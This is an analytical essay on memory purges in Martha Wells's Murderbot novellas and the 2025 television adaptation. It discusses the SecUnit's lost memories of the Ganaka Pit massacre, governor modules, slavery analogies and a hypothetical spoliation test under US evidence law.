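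A diary would not give back the experience of remembering, either. If the Company purged the narrator's memory again, the narrator could learn the facts from its diary, much as it learned them from the recordings at the mine, but it would have to trust an author it couldn't remember being. That would still be far better than what it had after the massacre, because the author would at least have been on its side.

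The narrator also leaves things out of its account. It never names the Company, which Križková takes as caution about exposing the Company. In *System Collapse*, the narrator goes further and hides something that happened to it.

### A false memory and the word "redacted"

*System Collapse* takes place just after *Network Effect*, on and above a planet where alien contamination can infect both machines and living tissue. Infected colonists had earlier held the narrator in an underground site so that it would become contaminated. At the start of the novel, ART and the humans have agreed with the narrator that it shouldn't go back down to the planet, "because of redacted". Wells repeats the word wherever an explanation would be expected. In the second chapter, the narrator is standing guard on a hill with little to do. It imagines walking away, "just walk until", then breaks off and says it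 will tag the section for deletion, though the passage remains in the text.

SuperSummary's *System Collapse* explains that the narrator is hiding an incident from before the novel begins, when a false memory of the contaminated site suddenly appeared in its archive. The narrator's performance dropped so fast that it shut down in front of the whole crew. The humans diagnosed a flashback, and Mensah suggested that the narrator's organic neural tissue was reacting as a traumatised human's would, though nobody had ever studied this in constructs. The characters don't name the condition, but a Fantasy Literature reviewer calls the novel "really built around Murderbot's PTSD".

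The false memory is worrying because it turned up in the archive, where the narrator normally checks what happened. If Mensah is right, the narrator's organic tissue put something there that never took place. Yet in the third chapter, the narrator credits that same tissue with saving it after its crash in *Exit Strategy*, because the tissue had also stored archival data. So the tissue can both preserve true memories and produce false ones, and the narrator may not be able to tell them apart by how vivid they are. It shows a little of this confusion in the second chapter, when it thinks about an alien virus taking over someone's brain: "Because that had happened. Almost happened."

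The false flashback casts some doubt on the narrator's images from Ganaka Pit. The massacre certainly happened, but nothing confirms any single image the narrator has of it, and its brain may have distorted or invented some of them. One false memory doesn't show that the older ones are false. The narrator presumably knows that the flashback was false because it has its other recordings from the planet and friends who were there, but the Company deleted the recordings it would need to check its images of the massacre.

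Hiding the flashback from the reader also differs greatly from losing a memory to a purge. When the narrator told ART that it didn't know why it had killed its clients, it was telling the truth. In *System Collapse* it tells Mensah that it doesn't know what is wrong with it, and she answers, in a passage a Goodreads reviewer quotes, "I think you might know." She thinks the narrator doesn't want to talk about it. The narrator still has the memory and can put it back into the story whenever it likes. The crew saw it shut down and ART monitors its performance, so the people who could help already know. The reader also knows where the gap is because the word "redacted" marks it, whereas the Company left no such mark when it deleted the massacre.

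Keeping quiet doesn't make the narrator feel better, and neither did the purge. It avoids decisions, catches itself standing still, and worries that it will shut down again while people depend on it. It does briefly go offline a second time. Eventually it says, "Something in me broke", and by the end of the novel it has told the reader about the flashback and accepted that it needs treatment. It could not have done the same after Ganaka Pit, because the Company had erased most of its memory of what happened there.

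## What does the television series change by wiping the narrator and restoring it?

In the television adaptation, the Company purges the narrator's memory again after the survey, and this time the narrator's friends recover it. Nothing like this happens in the first novella, *All Systems Red*. Chris and Paul Weitz created the series, *Murderbot*, for Apple's streaming service, with Alexander Skarsgård in the title role, and its ten episodes ran from May to July 2025. They follow the novella fairly closely until the last episode, "The Perimeter", where the purge drives most of the story.

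### Flashbacks before the finale

The series shows pieces of the massacre, which readers of the novella know only from the narrator's remarks. *Review of Murderbot* (Brett, 2026) describes the narrator reliving horrific memories while it repairs itself at the end of the first episode. To calm down, it recites lines from its favourite serial that it had used earlier to soothe a frightened scientist. The images recur several times during the season but, as in the books, don't explain why anyone died.

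The narrator is less sure of itself in the series than in the novella. In the eighth episode, it plugs into the data port of Gurathin, a survey team member with computer implants, to switch off his pain during surgery. Through the connection he discovers its private name and the 57 deaths, and he tells the others. In the novella it defends itself at this point, but on television it admits it isn't sure whether it killed the clients and agrees with Gurathin that it could be defective.

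### The purge and the strike

The narrator nearly dies shielding Mensah at the end of the ninth episode. At the start of the finale, it wakes on a table in a Company laboratory and asks about its clients. According to TV Obsessive's *Murderbot S1E10 Recap* (2025), two technicians mock it, wipe its memory and install a new governor module.

Meanwhile the survey team is asking Company officials for "their" SecUnit. The officials reply that the team only rented it, and when Mensah offers to buy it, they offer to sell her a better one. They also ask whether the team noticed anything wrong with the unit, because failing to report a fault would violate their contract.

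Ratthi, one of the scientists, then comes across the narrator and is delighted to see it. It doesn't recognize him, and it pulls a gun on him on another man's orders. TV Insider's *'Murderbot' Finale* recounts that Mensah still refuses to believe the data are completely gone. Moviedelic's *Murderbot Finale Recap and Ending Explained* attributes this to her belief that the narrator's organic tissue should have kept some memories.

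She is partly right. The Company sends the narrator and other SecUnits against a crowd of protesting workers. As the violence begins, images of the massacre return, the narrator stalls, and the crowd beats it to the ground. The Company then decides to scrap it in a vat of acid. *Murderbot ends on notes of melodrama and melancholy*, a review in The A.V. Club, calls the scene "genuinely horrifying" and suggests that the narrator's body still remembers the massacre.

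This agrees with the rule in *Artificial Condition* that a purge can't reach organic tissue. But it is odd that the tissue kept the massacre and apparently nothing of the survey team, for whom the narrator had just risked its life. One might expect the narrator at least to hesitate before aiming at Ratthi. Preston (2025) suggests in *How 'Murderbot' Beefed up the Plot for the Season Finale* that some experiences "ingrain themselves in us more deeply than others". The massacre was also older, and the narrator had relived it many times. A crowd of workers under attack may also have looked enough like the mine to bring the images back, whereas a short meeting with Ratthi had no such effect.

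### The copy and the injunction

Gurathin used to spy for the Company and knows its habits. He expects the Company to search the narrator's memory for anything valuable before deleting it, so a copy should still exist. He finds Landers, a former colleague who once supplied him with drugs and now works in data security, and pressures him into providing access to the Company's systems.

A search for recently wiped SecUnits turns up nothing. Gurathin knows the narrator had stored thousands of episodes of *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*, so he then searches for the show and traces those files to the rest of the narrator's memory. He downloads everything into his own brain, which makes him ill.

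Pin-Lee, the team's lawyer, is trying to save the narrator's body. The Company has refused to sell it and pointed out that the narrator's memory is gone anyway. Pin-Lee wins an injunction to seize the narrator as evidence and arrives with the order seconds before the narrator reaches the acid.

The recaps differ on why the Company gives way. Gizmodo's *The 'Murderbot' Finale Was Note-Perfect* mentions the threat of a lawsuit over the rival expedition that tried to kill the team. Moviedelic credits a publicity campaign by Mensah and a promise of silence in return for the SecUnit. TV Insider credits the injunction and says the reporters cared more about sex robots than about murdered scientists. The lawsuit and the injunction belong to the same legal fight, so they probably mattered more than the press.

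Gurathin then loads the memories back into the narrator. In Moviedelic's recap, the narrator first asks about missing episodes of *Sanctuary Moon*. Mensah tells it that the team has bought its contract and that it can do whatever it wants on Preservation. That night it tells Gurathin that it needs to "check the perimeter", which he understands as a goodbye, and it leaves on a transport ship.

### What the new ending adds

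The end of *All Systems Red* takes eight pages, by Preston's count. Mensah buys the narrator's contract and plans to take it home as its guardian, but the narrator slips away on a cargo ship because it doesn't want other people to decide what it wants. The series keeps these events but adds a rescue. The novella doesn't need one because, as The A.V. Club points out, the team never loses control of the narrator.

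In the finale, the narrator's friends and the viewer know exactly what it has forgotten, whereas after Ganaka Pit it had no friends who could fill the gap in its memory. Britt observes in *Why Murderbot's Season 1 Finale Is Perfect And Will Make You Cry* that we are outside the narrator's head for roughly half the episode, longer than ever before. Its sarcastic voice-over stops too, so viewers miss the narrator much as its friends do.

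An essay in Strange Horizons argues that the whole adaptation turns a story of isolation into one that is "communal and witnessed", and that personhood is recognition by others and doesn't depend on consciousness or memory. The finale fits the first claim very well, but the second seems too strong, since the narrator had thoughts and wishes even when every human around it took it for equipment. It needed its friends for protection, which they could give only because they already saw it as a person.

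Preston has mixed feelings about the rescue because it gives the human characters more to do but takes agency away from the narrator, whose decision to leave can then look sudden and ungrateful. In *Exit Strategy*, the narrator rebuilds its own mind, starting from *Sanctuary Moon*, whereas on television Gurathin uses the same serial to find the narrator's mind in somebody else's archive.

The series also adds the copy that the Company keeps. Wells's narrator describes purges as deletions and never mentions that the Company might keep what it removes. In the series, a purge begins with a search of the narrator's private memories, which the owner carries out for profit. For at least a while afterwards, the owner can undo the purge, but the narrator can't because it has forgotten that there is anything to look for. If the Company treated the Ganaka Pit recording the same way, someone at the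 Company may once have been able to see what happened.

Pin-Lee's injunction protected the narrator from destruction by having the court seize it as evidence, which was a strange way to rescue a friend because it still treated the narrator as a thing. The Company had already removed the memories that would make it useful as evidence, so the injunction saved only its body. Gurathin had to break into the Company's archive to get the memories, and the team needed both body and memories to get back the Murderbot they knew.

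### Is the restored narrator the same individual?

The purge in the finale goes further than the one after Ganaka Pit in the books, because it erases the narrator's memories of its friends and serials, and its knowledge that it was ever free. Gizmodo calls this a "factory reset".

There is a good case that the narrator survives the wipe. It has the same body and organic brain, and its restored memories come from its own storage. Once Gurathin has loaded them, it knows its friends and wants its serial back. TV Insider reports that loading them immediately restored its "personality". People also regard a patient who wakes from an anaesthetic as the same person, despite the gap.

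The comparison with an anaesthetic is imperfect because the narrator was active during the gap. It followed orders and threatened a friend, without the attachments that would have stopped it a few days earlier. The copy may also be incomplete. Gurathin warned that pieces of code could go missing, and Gizmodo's reviewer thought the narrator had changed. The narrator tells the team "I don't understand what's happening" and looks vacant, almost frightened.

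Another difficulty is that data can go anywhere. Suppose the team had accepted the Company's offer of a better SecUnit, and Gurathin had loaded the memories into that one. It would have greeted Ratthi as a friend, while the narrator's old body went into the acid with the images of the massacre still in its brain. If he had loaded them into both units, two SecUnits would have remembered saving Mensah, though only one of them had done it. So having the memories can't be enough to make something Murderbot, and Gurathin carried them for a while without becoming Murderbot.

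That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the narrator is just its data, but less of one for the narrator in the finale, because Gurathin puts the memories back into the brain they came from. The missing code doesn't seem to make the narrator someone else either, since people who lose memories through illness or injury remain themselves. A simpler explanation for the narrator's confusion is that it has just woken to find that its friends have bought it and it no longer has a job. Its departure doesn't show that the copying altered it, because it leaves in the same way in the novella, where nobody has wiped it.

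The new governor module is harder to explain. Preston can't see how restoring the memories would have hacked it, and The A.V. Club's reviewer also noticed that nobody appears to hack it again. This matters because a narrator with a working module would be free only for as long as its owners allowed. The novellas suggest a possible answer, because their narrator used stored specifications of the Company's systems for its first hack. If the television narrator did the same, getting its memory back would have given it the means to repeat the hack. The episode doesn't show whether this happened.

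The restored narrator seems to be the same individual. The purged SecUnit is a harder case, but it was probably the same individual too, without most of its memories. The images that stopped it in front of the workers came from its own past, and a new SecUnit would not have had them.

The purge was still dangerous. Without the copy, the narrator would have kept its worst memory and lost the evidence that it had ever been anything but a killer, including the rescue of the team. Its friends could have told it what happened, but the story would have seemed to be about someone else. They had wanted to free a friend and would instead have owned an obedient guard with a working governor module.

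### Will the second season return to Ganaka Pit?

Apple renewed the series on 10 July 2025, the day before the finale (Apple, 2025). Ford interviewed the Weitzes for *Chris Weitz and Paul Weitz 'Murderbot' Season 1 Success* in May 2026, on the eleventh of 71 planned days of filming. Apple announced the second-season cast on 19 August. It includes the actors who play the survey team and newcomers such as Michael Sheen and Steve Buscemi (The Futon Critic, *Your First Look at the Cast of "Murderbot" Season 2*, 2026).

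The second season has no official release date. Krajewski (2026) reports in *Hitowy serial science fiction od Apple TV z terminem premiery drugiego sezonu* that Buscemi has finished his scenes and expects the season in the summer of 2027.

The second season will very probably cover Ganaka Pit. In 2025 the executive producer David Goyer said in CinemaBlend's *I'm Glad Murderbot Season 2 Is Happening* that the plan was "kind of a mashup" of the next books but that nothing was firm. According to Krajewski, Paul Weitz has since said that the script uses the second, third and fourth books, the second being *Artificial Condition*. In *The Cast of 'Murderbot' Season 2 Is Ridiculously Stacked*, Eddy (2026) also expects the season to return to the mine. The finale suggests this too, since the narrator boards a ship bound for a distant mining facility. Chris Weitz told TV Insider that the narrator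 leaves because it "wants to discover what led it to this point". The investigation may be shorter than in Wells's version because the season has to fit in three books.

The series could also change the cause of the massacre. TV Obsessive's recap takes the strike scene as a hint that the Company had also ordered SecUnits to attack the 57 miners, perhaps during a strike, but concedes that the episode doesn't make this explicit. In Wells's version, nobody meant to kill anyone. If the Weitzes make the attack deliberate, the narrator's governor module would have been working as the Company intended, and the Company would have wiped the narrator's memory of carrying out an order.

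## Is the purge a means of controlling the worker?

Being able to delete a security unit's memories of what it has done gives the Company a good deal of power over the unit. But the Company already has the governor module, so it isn't obvious what a purge would add. That depends on which parts of the unit's mind the module doesn't control.

### Conceiving, desiring and performing

Slocombe and Dennis divide an action into three stages. A machine conceives of an action when it is a possible solution to a problem, desires it when it is the preferred solution, and then performs it. A governor could block an action at any of these stages. If it blocked conceiving, a construct couldn't imagine killing its owner. If it blocked desire, the construct could imagine the killing but would never prefer it. If it blocked only performance, the construct could plan a murder and want to commit it, but couldn't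 carry it out.

Wells's module seems to act almost entirely on a unit's behavior. The clearest case is Tlacey's ComfortUnit, which wants to kill her but can't. The module also restricts some of its speech, and ART reasons that the ComfortUnit is probably telling the truth because its module is engaged. Yet the ComfortUnit can propose killing all the humans, an idea the narrator suspects came from Tlacey, and can ask for help that might well end in Tlacey's death. Slocombe and Dennis conclude that the module stops some direct acts and some speech but allows indirect acts with the same result.

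For some rules, such as the one against rudeness to clients, the module punishes the act afterwards instead of preventing it, so the unit has to decide whether a remark is worth the pain. Anderson (2024) compares the module with autistic masking, the effort of hiding autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. The comparison suits such a device because masking changes what other people see but not the feelings underneath.

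Slocombe and Dennis compare the fictional module with real "ethical governors" designed by computer scientists. In Ronald Arkin's design, one of the earliest, a weapon's targeting system proposes a target and the governor vetoes unacceptable ones, such as religious sites. If the target is acceptable, the governor also chooses among weapons and release positions to limit the harm to bystanders. Like Wells's module, it lets the rest of the system propose any action and intervenes before the action happens. Designers keep such a governor separate because they can check a few simple rules more easily than a complicated system. But a separate module also gives hackers one obvious thing to attack, a drawback Slocombe and Dennis take from work by Vanderelst and Winfield, and the narrator hacked its own. Arkin wanted to keep a weapon within the laws of war, whereas the fictional module keeps a construct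 obedient to whoever owns it. GrayCris, for example, uses constructs to commit murder.

### What a purge can take away

A governor module controls what a security unit does, but the unit can still hate its owner. A purge targets the memories that give rise to hatred, loyalty and plans.

If Tlacey had purged her ComfortUnit, its module would have worked as before, but the unit would have lost its record of what she had done to it, and so its reasons for wanting her dead. The hatred might have stayed in its organic tissue. The narrator can tell that the ComfortUnit's anger is real and doesn't think it is aimed at all humans. After a purge it might be, because the unit could still be angry without knowing at whom. This is speculative, but something similar happened after Ganaka Pit, when the narrator forgot what had caused its horror and directed it at itself.

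A purge can also remove knowledge that a construct needs to think of an action. Without its file of system specifications, the narrator could hardly have considered switching off its module. The Company could presumably delete such a file if it knew to look for it. Deleting skills is riskier for the owner, because understanding security systems makes a SecUnit a better guard as well as more likely to escape.

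Loyalty is harder for the module to control. The module can punish a SecUnit for refusing to shoot a friend, but it can't make the SecUnit stop caring about the friend. In the television finale, a purge removes that attachment within hours.

A purge could also remove what a construct knows about its own treatment and about other ways of living. In *Exit Strategy*, the narrator fights a CombatUnit, a construct built as a soldier, and offers to hack its module and set it free. The CombatUnit doesn't answer at once, and the narrator reflects that "change is terrifying" to someone who has taken orders every second of its existence. Three accepts the same offer in *Network Effect*, and Menendez thinks the narrator's recordings persuaded it by showing it what life is like without strict rules to follow. If she is right, a SecUnit that remembers choosing something for itself is dangerous to its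 owner. The module could punish the SecUnit for acting on that memory, but removing the memory would take a purge.

However, the Company can't simply delete every unpleasant memory, because punishment deters a SecUnit only if the SecUnit remembers it or at least still fears it. The narrator could send ART recordings of what its punishments felt like, so the Company had evidently left some of those memories in place. A purge that removed every grievance would remove them too, and the owner would have to hope that enough fear remained in the SecUnit's tissue to deter it.

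### "A story about enslaved people"

In her 2024 Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University, Wells said she was surprised that many people took *All Systems Red* for "a cute robot story", because she thought she was writing about "slavery and personhood and bodily autonomy" (quoted in Grossberg, 2025, *Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy*). She also recalled a review of *Artificial Condition* that wondered why the narrator was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it. Tlacey's ComfortUnit appears in that novella, and Wells remarked that perhaps this had been too subtle.

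Liptak's *Machine revolt* reproduces another passage of the lecture, in which Wells discusses Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the first story to use the word "robot" in English. The play is about a slave revolt by artificial beings that a corporation made to serve humans. Wells said that Čapek was against enslaving sentient beings, but that many later stories imply it is somehow all right if humans created the being for that purpose. Freethought Blogs reproduces a passage in which she quotes the novelist Ann Leckie, who describes the usual AI takeover plot as a slave revolt with the slaves cast as overpowering villains.

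Menendez argues that the serials about rogue SecUnits help keep constructs enslaved. Corporations make both the serials and the constructs, and a public that has learned to fear rogues will feel safe only while the governor modules are working. Few people would be willing to shelter a SecUnit that got free. Menendez thinks profit explains all of this, because constructs earn their owners more when nobody regards them as persons. The abstract of her essay in Fantastika Journal adds that the narrator counts as subhuman and "therefore unable to be oppressed". Anyone who believes this would not consider a memory purge an injury to the SecUnit.

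Readers with very different politics agree that the security units are enslaved. Menendez blames corporate capitalism, while Grossberg, who founded the Libertarian Futurist Society, praises the series for its defence of self-ownership. Wells doesn't extend the argument to today's chatbots. In a 2025 Scientific American interview, *We’re Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, she said the narrator is a machine intelligence and ChatGPT is not, because in her view a large language model matches patterns in words and has no sentience.

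The passages these writers quote from the lecture are about ownership and the governor module, and none mentions the purge. Bharadwaj's phrase in *Home*, "mental slavery", comes closer to describing it. The phrase is a little too strong for the module, because Tlacey's ComfortUnit still has its own murderous thoughts, but it fits the purge better because a purge takes thoughts away.

In Wells's story, Bharadwaj writes that constructs "are all aware of what they are and what's been done to them". After a purge, this is only partly true. The narrator knows that the Company owned it, rented it out and wiped it, but not what happened during the time it lost. It can resent its treatment in general but can't accuse anyone of a particular act. Bharadwaj adds that the only choice constructs ever get is "obedience or pain and death". That describes the governor module exactly but doesn't apply to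 the purge, because nobody offers to let a SecUnit keep its memory if it obeys.

### Cut off from the past

The sociologist Orlando Patterson compared 66 slaveholding societies in *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* (Brown, 2009) quotes his definition of slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". Natal alienation means cutting people off from the ties they were born into. An enslaved person had no recognized claim on parents or more distant kin, no share in a community's memory, and no heritage to pass on to children. The master then brought this isolated person into his own world.

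Much of the definition fits constructs very well. According to Commentary's *The Unfree*, a review of Patterson's book, a master may disguise or play down his power over a slave, but he can always use it. The same is true of the power a governor module has over a well-behaved SecUnit. Inventories that list SecUnits as equipment show the dishonour. On the lost past, Brown cites the historian Trevor Burnard, who found that slaveholders in eighteenth-century Jamaica tried "to obliterate slaves' personal histories", with considerable success, as the Company can do to SecUnits with a machine.

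The word "natal" fits poorly because the narrator has no parents, ancestors or native language for a purge to take. It was already a stranger to everyone before any purge. Natal alienation is also mainly about a person's standing. An enslaved man might remember his mother even though the law and his master did not recognize the tie. A purge removes a construct's memory but does not change its standing, because the construct had none. The closest match is therefore with ties that a construct forms after its manufacture, such as the narrator's friendship with the survey team in the television series. The Company refuses to recognize that friendship when it tells the team that they only rented the unit, and it also deletes the narrator's memory of it.

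Brown objects to historians who treat Patterson's definition as a description of how enslaved people lived. He begins with the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786, where a woman who had sung and recited to the other captives died. The women had begun to mourn her when the crew ordered them below. The women protested so fiercely that the captain, fearing an insurrection, let several of them come up to watch the burial. Although they had lost their homes and kin, they had already formed a community that could grieve and bargain. Brown also doubts that people as broken as some accounts suggest could have organized the great Jamaican revolts, including the Coromantee Wars of the 1760s and the Baptist War of 1831 and 1832.

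The constructs in Wells's books support Brown's view surprisingly well. The four ComfortUnits at Ganaka Pit acted together even though they were property with working modules. The narrator had no memory of them and learned about them from a recording, but it later freed another ComfortUnit for their sake, which was something like a memorial.

The comparison shouldn't be pressed much further. Sorentino's *The Sociogeny of Social Death* discusses scholars who object to the spread of Patterson's term "social death" to every kind of exclusion. One of them, Jared Sexton, writes that it "is indexed to slavery and it does not travel". Wells's constructs are slaves in their story, so the objection doesn't entirely rule out applying the term to them. But a large part of what slavery did to people was to sell family members apart and make children inherit their parents' condition, and constructs have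 no families or children.

### Costly equipment

The Company may have purged the narrator's memory as a repair rather than as a means of control. When the narrator tells ART about the purge, it doesn't say why the Company carried it out. Mensah thinks of a SecUnit as "very expensively designed and equipped", and after Ganaka Pit the Company had one that still worked, apart from a governor module it had reason to distrust and an archive full of memories of dying clients. Replacing the module and clearing the archive would have cost less than building another SecUnit.

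The repair served a practical purpose, since the flashback in *System Collapse* and the returning images in the television finale both incapacitate the narrator, and clients would not pay for a guard that freezes. A company this stingy could be careless of a unit's safety and still be unwilling to throw away one it could rent out again, so Menendez's remark that SecUnits are more or less cannon fodder does not rule out that the Company valued this one.

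The memories the Company left in place are better evidence. In *Artificial Condition* the narrator still knows that clients tortured it for fun. If the Company had wanted a guard without grievances, it would have deleted that first. The narrator also knows that it has been purged, which a company careful about control would surely have concealed. These facts aren't conclusive, since the torture may have happened after the last purge, and the narrator may know about the purges only because they were incomplete. But if the file of specifications was already in the narrator's storage when the Company purged it, the Company overlooked the most dangerous thing it held. It looks as though somebody deleted an inconvenient episode and gave little thought to what the SecUnit might want afterwards.

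So the motive was probably commercial, at least in the novellas. The purge could still control the worker, because a practice can have effects that nobody intended. A cleaning firm might move its staff to a different building every month simply to fill gaps in the schedule. The cleaners would never get to know one another, so they would never compare wages or complain together, and the firm would gain a docile workforce without planning to. Similarly, a SecUnit that has lost the record of a bad contract can't blame its owner for it, whatever the technician intended.

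The motive does help predict what an owner would do next. A company that purged units to control them ought to stop if it found that purged units were more likely to rebel, while one that purged them as a repair might never check whether they were, and would change its practice only when it found a cheaper repair.

### How well did it work?

The Ganaka Pit purge failed badly as a means of control, because it helped drive the narrator to hack its new governor module, the act the Company most needed to prevent. The purge was incomplete, and the memories that remained frightened the narrator into doing this. A complete purge would have left it without that fear. If its memory had been intact, it might have noticed that every machine in the mine had malfunctioned at once, and it would then have had less reason to blame its own module.

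There are reasons not to make too much of this. The only evidence for the motive is the narrator's word, and in "Compulsory" it admits that it doesn't always know why it does things. Fear also wouldn't have been enough without the specifications. Three switched off its governor module after watching someone else's recordings, so a construct can want its freedom without a half-remembered massacre of its own.

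The narrator is also very unusual. It says the Company purged it "a few times", and only one of those purges is known to have led to a hack. Other SecUnits have presumably been purged and kept working with their modules engaged. Readers learn about purges from the SecUnit that escaped control, which may make the method look less reliable than it is.

Even in this case, the Company lost surprisingly little. Menendez explains that the narrator kept working for years after the hack because constant monitoring prevented it from leaving on its own. In her lecture, Wells said that the narrator could have gone on a killing spree but decided instead to "half-ass its job" and watch its serials. The Company collected rent on the narrator the whole time, then sold it to Mensah.

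## Whose wrongs does the purge hide?

When the Company purged the narrator's memory, it deleted a recording that one of the killers had made of the massacre. Several parties had done wrong by then, and the recording would have been better evidence against some than against others.

### Five wrongs and a rescue attempt

The rival mine's sabotage killed 57 people and four ComfortUnits. The narrator's storage probably held evidence against the saboteurs, such as when it lost control, which system the signal came from, and perhaps the code itself. The Company's purge removed all of that, but the best evidence survived in the mine's own computers. They still held the technicians' conversation about the strange code, and enough else for the narrator to work out who had sent it and why.

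The Company may have been negligent, if it supplied the mine's SecSystem along with the guards. Apparently no safeguard kept the code out of SecSystem or stopped it from spreading to the guards. The saboteurs weren't trying to reach SecSystem, which suggests weak defences more than a skilled attack. The purge did more damage to the evidence of this possible negligence, because the Company owned the SecUnit and outsiders had no other way to examine it. The Company also rented the narrator to the survey team, who learned about the 57 deaths only midway through the contract. A SecUnit with its memory intact might have let something slip to a client sooner.

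The SecUnits did much of the killing, though none of them chose to. A miner's sister who wanted to know how he died could learn the cause of the massacre from the mine's recordings, but those might not show which SecUnit killed him or whether he died quickly. The best evidence would have been that SecUnit's own recording, which in the narrator's case the Company permanently deleted.

Using a thinking being as a weapon wrongs the SecUnit, even on a contract where nobody dies. The Company does this, and its clients pay it to do so. The purge hides very little of this wrong because the practice is legal and public. Eason (2023), in *Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism*, points out that the Rim treats its human workers as company assets too, but that people can abuse SecUnits more openly. Even the history is available in old programmes. Križková cites a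 passage in *Exit Strategy* about a fictionalized documentary on early space exploration, in which the forerunners of SecUnits contained parts from badly injured or sick humans but "got to choose their assignments" and the people they worked with. The Rim could evidently have had part-human machines without taking away their choice.

The purge didn't hide all of the ordinary abuse by clients either, since the narrator remembers being tortured. If anyone had complained, the Company would presumably have counted as the injured party, because the clients had damaged its equipment.

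The ComfortUnits' courage also disappeared from memory. The official record lists 57 fatalities, presumably not counting the four ComfortUnits, since constructs are considered equipment. The stated cause, "equipment failure", puts them in the same category as the machines they were trying to stop. The narrator can report what the ComfortUnits noticed and what they decided to do, so some trace of their reasoning must have survived in the mine's systems. Before the purge, the narrator may have had its own recording of them walking into the fighting, but afterwards it didn't know that anyone had tried to save it.

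### The killer SecUnit as a scapegoat

Menendez thinks the sabotage was easy to cover up because people already believed that SecUnits murder their clients. She calls this supposedly murderous nature "a convenient scapegoat". When SecUnits really do kill someone, a public raised on the corporations' serials isn't surprised and doesn't ask who else was involved. The saboteurs get away with it, and the deaths seem to confirm what the serials show.

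The narrator's mistake supports her, since even a SecUnit looked for the cause only inside its own head. So does the account that reached the survey team, in which a single SecUnit was to blame for all 57 deaths.

The public record fits the argument less well. Whoever wrote the entry could have blamed the SecUnits, and everyone in the Rim would have believed it. Instead, the entry lists a mining accident caused by "equipment failure", which is more likely to make a reader worry about the drills than about SecUnits. Perhaps the mining companies didn't want to alarm their workers, who had SecUnits guarding them every day. But then they were hiding the SecUnits' involvement as well as the sabotage.

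The argument also doesn't explain the purge. The rival mine stood to gain if people blamed the SecUnits, but the Company did the purging, and it had no obvious reason to protect someone who had wrecked its property. Menendez mentions that somebody wiped the narrator's memory but gives no motive. Her argument seems stronger as an account of a prejudice that all the corporations profit from without coordinating. The essay in Strange Horizons takes a similar view of the line between persons and property, calling it "always in the service of those who profit".

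### Did the Company mean to hide anything?

An owner may purge a security unit's memory to hide what happened, or may purge it for another reason and hide what happened only as a side effect. The two cases are easy to confuse at Ganaka Pit because the result looks the same.

The Company had good reason to want the sabotage known. It sells bonds, so it probably faced claims for the deaths. "Equipment failure" would make a claimant suspect whoever had supplied the equipment, whereas the truth would have implicated the rival mine. The Company also knew how to pursue another corporation. At the start of *Artificial Condition*, the narrator sees a news report about the aftermath of the first novella, in which GrayCris killed the members of another survey group, DeltFall. The Company, DeltFall, Preservation and three other independent governments have joined forces against GrayCris, though some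 of these allies are fighting each other over jurisdiction and who should pay.

The same report includes security recordings from the survey. One shows the narrator's view as it searched the DeltFall habitat and found the bodies. So a SecUnit's recordings can become public quickly when they show somebody else's crime.

The Company might also have preferred silence because any customer who heard the full story would wonder about their own guards. A vague account of equipment failure would hurt its business much less.

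The Company might also have been protecting data unrelated to the massacre. The narrator says nobody is as paranoid as the Company about data it "collects and/or steals", and Menendez notes that SecUnits both guard their clients and mine their data. The Company may not have wanted to send a SecUnit full of one client's secrets to work for another. In that case, it would have been deliberately hiding its spying rather than the killing. Still, the narrator remembers a good deal about its other contracts, so the Company can't have applied this policy very consistently.

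The records at the mine are the strongest evidence against a careful cover-up by the Company. The narrator finds them just by plugging itself in, and a company with something to hide would surely have deleted the technicians' conversation.

The novella doesn't seem to explain why the records survived. They may have belonged to the mine's owners, so that the Company had no access to them. Perhaps nobody wanted to go back down for old files, or investigators saw the recordings and assumed that nobody else would look in an abandoned tunnel. The last possibility would fit the narrator's suspicion about Ganaka Pit's absence from the map. A closed and unmapped mine hides its records fairly well even if nobody deletes them. But whoever controlled the mine or the maps would then be responsible for the cover-up, and nothing connects them with the technicians who purged the narrator.

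### A test from American evidence law

American courts use Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) to decide whether someone deleted data in order to hide it, and the rule offers a stricter way to test the Company's behaviour. Wells doesn't make this comparison, and neither do Menendez or Slocombe and Dennis. The rule has no force in the Corporation Rim, so suppose that a dead miner's family sues the Company in an American federal court.

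*Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in *Judicature*, explains the rule, which took its present form in December 2015. The rule applies to electronic information that one side in a lawsuit should have kept but lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. If nobody can restore or replace the information, the court may order measures to make up for any harm to the other side's case. The court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the side that lost it, or even decide the whole case against that side, only if that side meant to deprive the other of the information.

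The rule covers information in any medium from which someone can retrieve it. The narrator's data storage would qualify, but the residue in its organic tissue presumably wouldn't.

In an American court, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable. The Company sells bonds and should have expected claims after 57 deaths, so it would almost certainly have had a duty to keep the recording. Whether a lawsuit was foreseeable in the Rim is less certain, because many workers there are indentured. The dead at DeltFall had governments to support them, but the miners may have had nobody with the money or standing to sue.

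The Company seems to have taken no reasonable steps to preserve the memories. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a court held that a company must suspend its routine deletion of documents once it expects to be sued. The Company instead deleted the relevant memories. It might point to *Marten Transport v. Plattform Advertising*, where a firm lost a computer's browsing history during a routine replacement and the court found no fault with its precautions. But a guard that was present at 57 deaths is much more obviously evidence than an old office computer.

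The Company has a stronger argument on whether the lost information can be replaced. The recordings in the mine are enough if the family wants to prove sabotage, and under the rule a court wouldn't regard that information as lost. But there may be no substitute for the purged memory if the family wants to know what this SecUnit did. A hidden backup like the one in the television finale would change that, but the novellas mention none.

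The loss also has to harm the family's case, which lawyers call prejudice. *Amended Rule 37(e)* cites a decision that having to piece events together from several sources isn't enough to show prejudice. A family that blamed the rival mine would therefore have a weak claim of prejudice, provided somebody told it where to find the other evidence. It would have a stronger claim if it blamed the Company's poor security, since the SecUnit's storage might have shown how the code got past its defences.

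The last question is intent, where the case against the Company is weak. The Company deleted the memory deliberately, but a court would ask why. Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*, stresses that severe measures require a specific intent to keep the information out of the lawsuit; even gross negligence isn't enough. A party that followed a routine policy in good faith is in a stronger position, and purging may have been routine for SecUnits.

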